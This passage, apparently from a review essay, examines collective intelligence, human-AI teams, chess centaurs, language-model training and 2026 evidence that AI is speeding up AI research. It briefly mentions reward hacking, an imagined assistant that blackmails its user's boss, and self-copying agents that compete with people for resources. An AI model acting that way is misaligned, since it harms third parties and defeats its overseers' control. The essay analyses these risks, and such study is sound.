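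The pattern of connections in a group also affects how well it searches for solutions. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews experiments on such searches, picturing good solutions as peaks in a landscape. If there is one peak and every step uphill leads towards it, a densely connected group does best because good solutions spread quickly. If there are many peaks of different heights, the same group can settle on a mediocre one before anybody finds a better one. Sparser connections slow the spread of solutions and give people time to explore. Groups can also start with few connections and add more over time, so that members explore separately before pooling what they find.

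Hemmatian and colleagues cite work in which people who saw one another's estimates came to agree more closely and became more confident, but were less accurate as a group. Heylighen's 1996 web strengthened the links that the most readers followed, so it could have had the same effect on a hard problem. Because more connection can make a group less accurate, a global brain would need some way to keep its members from agreeing too soon.

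### Why the hundredth member adds so little

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and someone averages their answers. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average then combines *n* terms for individuals and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs:

Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

As the group grows, the second term in the final bracket shrinks because people's separate mistakes cancel out, but the first term, ρ, stays the same. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so if ρ = 0.25, the average's typical error can never fall below half of one person's. The table gives the typical error of the average, with one person's error set to 1.

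| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses this limit through an effective number of independent members, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With ρ = 0.25, ten people count as about three independent ones, a hundred count as 3.9, and no crowd counts as more than four, which is the problem Wells saw with his hundred clerks.

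An error that everyone makes in the same direction is worse still. If everyone underestimates the cost of a bridge by a third, their average is also a third too low, and this bias adds to the error in the table. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) models this bias by letting members be wrong on average.

The limit of four applies to averages, but votes can exceed it. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) models a crowd whose members either all copy one opinion, with some probability, or vote independently. Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and the crowd copies one opinion a quarter of the time. When a crowd of a million votes independently, its majority is almost always right, so overall the crowd is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1). Four independent voters who settle ties with a coin are right only 65 per cent of the time. The value of a large crowd therefore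 depends on how its members come to share errors, as well as on how strongly those errors correlate.

A large crowd of similar people benefits most from adding someone who makes different mistakes. Suppose a machine's typical error is 0.5, the same as that of the million-person crowd in the ρ = 0.25 column, but its errors are uncorrelated with the crowd's. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the error to 0.35, a larger improvement than adding a billion more people would bring.

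### People working with AI, 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations, so −0.5 means the combination did half a standard deviation worse.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
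|---|---|
| Against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Against the better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Against the better of the two, when the person was better | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. About 85 per cent of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did better than the better of the two alone, but there were only 34 such results and the gain was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

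Whether combining people with AI helped depended most on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people worked on two tasks with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference.

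The way errors combine suggests another reason, which would apply even if people knew nothing about which answers to trust. The example is again a crowd with a typical error of 0.5 and a machine whose mistakes are unrelated to the crowd's, but now the machine improves.

| Machine's error | Error with equal weights | Error with the best weights | Weight the people should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% |
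| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.098 | 4% |

When the machine is as accurate as the people, giving both equal weight works very well. When its error is a fifth of theirs, equal weights produce an error two and a half times the machine's own, and even the best weights reduce the machine's error by only 2 per cent. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.2 or more in the last row, giving the people any positive weight makes the answer worse. The correlation may well be that high if the machine has learned from people's writing.

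Most of the AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than those of 2026. Each time an AI overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the group where combining the two usually helped to the group where it usually hurt. But the experiments also tested a narrow way of working together, in which the person and the AI nearly always each did the whole task and then the person made the final choice. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the work from the start. These showed a gain of 0.22, which is again too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable.

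### Trials with language models

One large 2025 comparison, *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models, across 2,133 written descriptions of patients. Groups of physicians and models together were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and groups made up of only one or the other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adding just one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, noticeably improved the diagnoses. The physicians and the models made different kinds of mistakes, as the correlated-error formula requires.

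This is the best evidence in this period that people can improve on strong AI models. But the physicians helped because they misjudged different patients than the models did, and that benefit may not last once the models make far fewer mistakes. The cases were also written descriptions, so someone had already chosen which details to include.

It also matters that the researchers combined the answers by calculation, so no physician had to decide whether to believe a model. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, left that decision to ordinary people. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to go for help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent,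 no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details and often failed to adopt the model's correct suggestions.

In the diagnosis study, each side contributed its own knowledge, whereas in the British trial the model's knowledge could be used only through a conversation with someone who knew less. A network connecting billions of people to AI systems would include many conversations like those in the British trial. Groups made only of AI agents also have trouble using their experts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), such groups performed at least as well as their average member but worse than their best.

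### Chess teams

In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, tried the idea in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but that this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

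In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs won, using three computers at once. Kasparov attributed their win to a better way of working. They knew how to direct their programs to examine the right positions deeply and how to use the results. For some years, technology writers cited this result as proof that people with machines would beat machines alone.

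Then the programs kept improving. The chess rating scale turns the gap between two players, *d*, into the score that the weaker one can expect:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The best chess programs now have ratings roughly 800 points above those of the best people, though the comparison is approximate because the two groups rarely play each other. With that gap, a person would be expected to score about 1 point in 101 games under the rating formula. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, most games at the highest level now end in draws. This may be only because two perfect players might always draw, but it leaves people little chance to make a difference.

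A person who improves a weak program's play can make a stronger program's play worse, even if his own skill stays the same. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in 10 positions out of 100. The person working with it replaces half of the bad moves with good ones, but also replaces 2 per cent of the good moves with bad ones. In 100 positions, he repairs 5 moves and spoils 1.8, so the team plays better than the program alone. If the program improves until it chooses only 1 bad move in 100, the same person repairs half a move on average and spoils about two, so the program would play better alone. To be useful again, he would have to overrule the program much less often or judge its moves much more accurately, which gets harder as its remaining mistakes become subtler.

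People had also contributed indirectly, through centuries of recorded games and the opening theory that players built on them. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, although people had still written the learning program and chosen the game. It then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time.

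The chess example applies only partly to other work, because the rules of chess fix the goal and every game ends with an undisputed result. In most other work, somebody has to decide what is worth doing and whether the outcome is good, so a person could remain useful there even after losing to AI in every contest of skill.

### Who does the research in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He had chosen the problem and the early direction, much as Licklider in 1960 expected people to do. Licklider also expected people to judge the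 results, but a computer program checked every step of this proof.

In Alpöge's account, his share of the work shrank as the project went on, much as the human share did in chess over a longer period. But choosing a good direction at the start may take little of the effort and still decide whether a project succeeds. The account doesn't show how much he contributed overall, because nobody has reported how Claude would have done on the same problem without a mathematician to guide it. In chess, anyone can make that comparison by letting the program play alone.

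In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still led about three quarters of the work, but the share was changing so quickly that the figure is a better guide to the direction of change than to what the share will be in another six months.

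Google DeepMind's figures look more favourable to people. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that about 88 per cent of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab had also seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

The two companies counted different things, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. A project that Claude leads under supervision could easily consist of code changes that a person steered. Anthropic would count that project as AI-led, while Google would count its changes as needing a person. Neither figure measures time. A change that needs one minute of an engineer's attention counts the same as one that needs a week, so the 88 per cent can't be used in Amdahl's law to calculate how much people limit the speed of the work.

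The figures also don't show whether the person's involvement improves the result. Hemmatian and colleagues expect people to become gatekeepers in many mixed groups, deciding what passes between a network of AI agents and everyone else. An engineer who steers a code change may be catching a serious mistake, or may be like the chess player who spoils more moves than he repairs. To find out, a lab would have to let similar changes through with and without the engineer and compare the outcomes, as the experiments of 2020 to 2023 did for tasks involving birds and hotel reviews.

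## What language models did to the older arguments, 2020 to 2026

In 2012, Heylighen and Chalmers disagreed about whether a machine could become superintelligent apart from the global brain. Neither had language models in mind. These models attracted wide attention from 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 proved able to handle many tasks when given only a few written examples. They are hard to place in the older debate because most of their knowledge comes from the writing of a very large network of people, but they then run as artificial systems that one company can own.

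### How a company makes a language model

The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous amount of text. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), the training program strengthens the connections that produced a prediction if it resembles the real continuation, and weakens them if it doesn't. After billions of documents, the connections record a great deal of what people know, because knowledge helps with prediction. Some geography helps the network predict the word after "the capital of Peru is", and arithmetic helps it predict the last line of a worked sum.

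Researchers measure progress by the model's loss on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of words, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it is 4, as though the model were always choosing among four equally likely words. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor.

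The second stage is reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, such as by comparing a sum with its known result or running a program's tests. People can rate the answers when no program can check them. This stage can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

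Both camps can claim language models as support for their view. In 1996 Heylighen and Bollen expected millions of web users to supply the common-sense facts that AI programmers could never finish writing down. The users did supply them, and pretraining depends on them. But companies copied that knowledge into models whose connections stay fixed after training, so a model can answer questions about Peru whether or not anyone is still writing about Peru. This is close to Goertzel's 2011 prediction that some artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems would use the global brain as an incubator and then leave it behind. Practice on tasks with checkable answers makes a model less dependent on the network, because some of what it learns that way isn't in anything people have written.

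### Learning without a body

Heylighen's 2012 argument started from the claim that intelligence needs rich interaction with the world. Pretraining gives a model only text, without senses or limbs, yet Heylighen now credits language models with "remarkable intelligence" and says their answers are almost impossible to tell from those of a person with very broad expertise. His earlier claim was wrong if it meant that an intelligent system must interact with the world itself.

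He now defends the weaker claim that somebody had to interact with the world, though not necessarily the machine. Over thousands of years, billions of people observed the world, tested their ideas and condensed the results into concepts, procedures and scientific laws, which the models then absorbed. This is surely right about the past, but it gives people a lasting role only if the written record leaves out something that a machine needs and cannot get another way.

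Heylighen's example of such a gap is crime. Statistics show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system can predict who will commit one and when, because nobody has reliable data on what everyone is feeling and doing. This limits a global brain about as much as it limits a machine. Connecting everyone would help only if people reported their intentions, and criminals have little reason to do that. The case for the network is stronger when people know things they would willingly share, for example when a nurse has noticed that a patient has stopped eating.

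Reinforcement learning also makes the image of a brain in a vat less apt. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is interacting with something outside itself. A computer is a far more limited environment than a hospital, but it returns results within seconds and allows thousands of attempts. Machines should therefore improve fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, as it is in software and much of the work of building AI.

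### Preferences that nobody programmed

Heylighen was mostly right about the second step, that engineers cannot program values directly into a machine. A shopper may weigh price, safety, beauty and twenty other things without being able to say how much each one counts, so nobody can write those weights into a program. Language models avoid this problem by picking up preferences from text. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will choose something like "morally wrong", because that is how people would complete it. Heylighen calls these acquired preferences and contrasts them with the inherent values of an organism that has to keep itself alive.

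In 2012, however, this step was meant to show that a machine apart from society would lack the values to guide its own improvement. A model that has learned people's preferences from their writing can be guided by those preferences, so this obstacle is largely gone.

Heylighen now uses the second step to argue that a language model's knowledge and values cannot be separated. He is arguing against Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen thinks a language model would never propose this, because every step of its plan has to be a plausible continuation of what people write. A machine that ignored such learned values and judged every plan by a single goal would have too many possibilities to examine. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about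 60 turns, there are 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Chess is a poor example for this argument. AlphaZero had one fixed goal, winning, and became one of the strongest players in the world without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences, because it learned from practice which moves were worth considering. Heylighen is right that an intelligent system needs a sense of what is relevant, but it can learn this from practice, for whatever goal its training rewards. Practice may not work as well in the real world, which is much less tidy than chess, but the number of possibilities doesn't settle whether it will.

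The argument also depends on pretraining, where only plausibility counts. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a step can become likely because it worked, even if it would look strange in a book. Heylighen himself describes one known result, reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in its measure of success. He also imagines an assistant that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on special training, called guardrails, to prevent this. He would have little need for guardrails if unethical steps were as improbable as he maintains elsewhere.

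Heylighen thinks some forms of AI could be unsafe. If agents could copy themselves with variations, natural selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might then evolve interests of their own and compete with people for resources such as electricity.

### Whether self-improvement levels off

The third step was that a closed system that keeps improving itself will converge on a limit. Nobody could test this in 2012. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing.

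METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI can speed up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a rate 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

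In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

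The 80 per cent matters more to Heylighen's argument than the doubling, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which human researchers had developed.

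If METR is right, though, the change is larger than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the reasons. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her model, a system's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so if compute grows at rate *c* and efficiency at rate *s*, capability grows at *c* + *s*. To double that total while *c* stays the same, efficiency has to grow at a new rate:

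*s*′ = 2(*c* + *s*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*

If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, *s*′ is three times *s*. If efficiency contributed twice as much as compute, *s*′ is two and a half times *s*. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computers to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computers grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate then takes nine times the labour. As the easy ideas run out, keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, close to the factor of twelve that Anthropic employees informally report.

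These estimates already allow for diminishing returns. The pace of progress depends on whether better models add enough research labour to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose each doubling of capability makes the next one twice as hard, and the supply of computers for experiments is fixed. By Cotra's square-root rule, the pace holds steady if each doubling multiplies research labour by four. If it multiplies labour by ten, progress speeds up by more than half, and if it only doubles labour, progress slows by about 30 per cent. Heylighen is right that returns diminish, but progress levels off only if the extra labour fails to make up for it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

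The factor of ten for labour is the weakest part of this reasoning, because it depends on the model's assumptions and employees' self-reports. Measuring how much code they write can't confirm it either. In a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, one reader points out that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and output requires both kinds of work in fixed proportions, faster coding can at most double their output.

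### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

The main counterexample is Google DeepMind, which in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI already wrote most of its production code. AI can evidently do much of a laboratory's programming without making its models improve significantly faster. But in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

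Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its old pace. AI would then contribute a great deal without any visible acceleration. Google's October finding still counts against a rapid explosion, because an explosion requires AI's help to more than offset the growing difficulty.

OpenAI's data are weaker evidence of self-improvement than Anthropic's, though they look more dramatic. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models on text from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

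gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. The writer, who posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, compared with about 0.12 for nine months at the new rate. But the old rate includes the period when pretraining was stuck, so it probably understates what the delayed research was worth.

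The sudden improvement also did not appear in two broader indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If so, a model can get much better at predicting text without its capabilities improving as much.

None of these companies is a closed system in Heylighen's sense. Their researchers choose questions and run experiments, new chips arrive, and customers bring in problems from outside. His third step may still hold for a machine that only reasons about itself, but nobody is trying to build superintelligence that way. If METR is right, people and AI systems working together at Anthropic sped up as a group. That group is a human-AI collective, but it is private and nothing like a global brain.

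### What the network does not receive

Heylighen's fourth step was that every advance in stand-alone machines also helps the network, which has people's experience as well. METR's assessment shows how this can fail. Anthropic withheld findings because they would have helped the network, describing its redactions as aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Companies also use some models before the public can, or without ever releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. The data from internal models make that much harder to believe. The rest of the network may therefore not see an acceleration until it has been under way for some time.

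Knowledge moves much more freely from the network to the machine. When scientists publish a result or volunteers correct an encyclopaedia, any AI company can include the text in its next training run. By 2026 the fourth step was nearly backwards, because most public advances in the network could help the machine, while the machine's owner chose which of the machine's advances to share.

There are exceptions. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve even though it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Both men wanted shared measures that would help companies control the pace of AI development. But a loss curve shows how fast a company's models are improving, which is much less useful to a rival than knowing how the company improved them.

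A delay in sharing discoveries sets the network back further when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, keeping a discovery secret for six months leaves outsiders as far behind as a year of secrecy did before. Goertzel objected in 2015 that a machine might become dominant before the global brain matured. Each increase in speed strengthens that objection unless discoveries also spread faster.

### Heylighen's restatement of 2026

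In August 2026 Heylighen again argued that a self-improving machine was unlikely to become godlike and that a global brain was the more likely development. He gave three reasons to expect diminishing returns from self-improvement. Extra computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, but most decisions concern people, markets or ecosystems, where reliable information is limited. Language models have already absorbed most of what people have written, so further training on the same material should add less and less. And a machine that works only on itself cannot discover facts about the outside world that are missing from its data.

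People would get those facts by interacting with the world, guided by experience, hypotheses and a sense of what matters. Instruments, robots and AI would support them. Heylighen pictures billions of people and AI systems compensating for each other's limits by continuously exchanging data and suggestions. He adds that this will work better if their values are well aligned.

His distinction between structured and open-ended problems has some support. He cites two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. METR's results do not contradict this, because its main measure covered well-specified tasks. People may still be essential to decide which questions to ask, even at a company where AI does much of the work.

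But Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that an intelligence explosion could begin with improvement in just one ability, if that ability included creating systems that had more of it. AI research is a promising candidate, because many of its results, such as whether a new training method lowers the loss, are quick to check. A company's AI could become far better than people at designing AI while remaining no better than anyone at predicting an election. Its successors could then work on the harder problems.

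The lack of new facts would not necessarily stop them. A company can buy microscopes, hire laboratories and collect information from its customers. People might run the instruments, but they would then be contributing observations and little of the thinking. Heylighen is right that computation alone cannot reveal what happens inside a living cell. To show that the global brain has an advantage, he would also have to explain why one company could not get enough of the missing information itself.

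People and AI may not always be able to compensate for each other's weaknesses either. In chess, people could correct their programs' weaknesses until the remaining ones became too subtle for people to see. If open-ended research differs from chess, progress at the laboratories should slow as they run out of work with checkable results. If the acceleration continues and AI also begins to outperform people at choosing research questions, Heylighen's case will be much harder to defend.

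### Two ways to combine the machine and the network

Some writers think superintelligence and collective intelligence were never alternatives. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents in the making. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know while leaving out nearly all the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. On this view, a better model is an improvement in collective intelligence and so cannot be its rival.

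This describes pretraining well. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, because a model that finds a new solution by trial and error does more than pass on what somebody else knew. Markets also produce results no trader planned, but they stop when the traders go home, whereas an AI agent can continue a long task while nobody is using it. Evans later co-wrote the article forecasting an intelligence explosion among people and AI agents, in which the models play a more active part.

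Goertzel accepts machines as agents, since he counts early AGI systems among the members of the global brain that he expects to become superintelligent. Its members might eventually connect far more closely than people can today. In what he calls a mindplex, minds with their own goals and knowledge could put thoughts directly into one another, lend each other copies of themselves, or merge temporarily. Software could probably do this long before people could. The philosopher Susan Schneider has questioned whether a person would survive such a merger.

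According to Goertzel, a machine takeover looks very different if people gradually become the machines, at "a pace slow enough" to feel like a transition to a new kind of humanity. That condition is hard to meet. If Cotra's naive extrapolation is right, AI could become superintelligent within a year, and billions of people are unlikely to change how they connect to machines in that time. Farrell and colleagues do not need a slow transition, because they see the models as already part of human culture.

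Goertzel also worries about ownership, and accuses large technology companies and selected governments of pushing for a Singularity that they control. His global brain needs early AGI systems to join a network open to the rest of humanity, but the companies that build these systems make money by controlling access to them. The group that METR studied already combined people and AI, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep outsiders from learning how the group worked.

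## Groups of AI agents as a third possibility, 2025 and 2026

The research group that METR studied at Anthropic still depended on its people, whereas an AI collective would need people for little or none of its work. Drexler's services were an early design for such a collective. By 2025 developers were connecting language-model agents into teams, so researchers could compare groups of agents with single agents. Whether a group does better depends heavily on the task.

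### A plural intelligence explosion

In March 2026 Evans and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that the next intelligence explosion would be plural and would include people. They drew on historical precedents and on the fact that an agent with a hard task can already copy itself, give each copy a different part and recombine the results. They imagine this happening at several levels. An agent starts a debate among participants with different points of view, and a participant that meets a problem it cannot solve starts a smaller debate. The extra groups disappear once they have solved their problems.

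People would take part in what Evans and colleagues call "centaurs", groups that combine people and AI. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and anyone might join and leave several centaurs in a day.

The article makes a better case for using many agents than for including people. Copies of an agent that divide a task and recombine the results don't need a person at any stage. Evans and colleagues insist that people will stay in the loop, but their main reason is the political one that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a good reason to want people in the network, but it doesn't show that they would make the network more capable. And if one agent makes all the copies, assigns their tasks and merges their results, the group may still be a single system.

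### Debate inside one model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas had also worked on the main experiment behind the article, which Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. They then used another language model to count signs of conversation in the written reasoning: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them.

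DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of R1's reasoning. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five perspectives, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. The judge was fairly reliable when tested on transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four.

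The researchers then changed a model while it was running. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose a feature that activated on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They tested the model on Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

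But most of this gain seems to come from surprise rather than from conversation in general. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Someone who is surprised by a result checks it, and the altered model checked its results almost six more times per problem. A statistical analysis attributed only about a quarter of the gain to checking and three similar habits. It doesn't show whether conversation accounts for the rest.

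Training experiments gave stronger evidence. Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common although they were not rewarded. A version trained first on written dialogues learned faster than one trained first on monologues about the same problems, reaching 38 per cent accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28 per cent. In a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap had grown to 40 per cent against 18 per cent after 150 steps.

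Questioning and disagreement evidently help these models to reason, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is social. The models learned from human writing, in which one person often tests an idea by imagining someone else's objections. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning comes from a simulated group or from one mind simulating a discussion. The voices also share one network and one body of knowledge, unlike Wells's specialists. Nobody can test a voice on its own, so nobody can tell whether the group outperforms its best member.

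If anything, the experiment supports the single-system hypothesis. Grace suggested in 2014 that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times, and reasoning models seem to do roughly that. There is less reason to build a group as one model becomes able to reproduce more of the group's advantages internally.

### DeepMind's bar and its four routes

Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for artificial superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in about a tenth of the time or less. The date matters because people become more capable as their tools improve, and with good enough technology the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

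For example, 20,000 experts do 200,000 person-years of work in ten years, and the machine would have one year to do better. At 50 times human speed, 4,000 copies of an expert-level AI would do as much thinking in that year. A company with a million copies would have 250 times that many, so the amount of thinking is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a collective. Its members would also have to divide the problem and combine their results at least as well as the experts did, and nobody knows how well a million copies could do that.

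Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- larger models with more data and computing power
- new kinds of algorithm
- groups of agents that act together
- AI that speeds up AI research

The routes overlap and do not exclude one another, and progress on one can speed up the rest. Running billions of fast copies of human-level AI would be part of the first route, but the result would be a group. A group could also work on improving AI, including how its own members cooperate, which would combine the third route with the fourth. The question of whether the first superintelligence will come from a better model or a larger group may therefore have no clear answer, because the same project is likely to pursue both.

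Groups of agents have advantages that groups of people lack. Bostrom noted that copies can share memories, so a lesson one copy learns can reach all the others without teaching. Agents built on the same model can even share the numerical adjustments that learning makes to their connections. Fast communication might also make large organisations flatter. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who can talk to every employee, whereas a human one depends on layers of managers. Alternatively, the agents could coordinate through market prices, with nobody in charge.

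But fast communication may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's argument that people developed deep abstractions partly because they can exchange so little information. Machines that can send each other everything may have less need to work out what matters.

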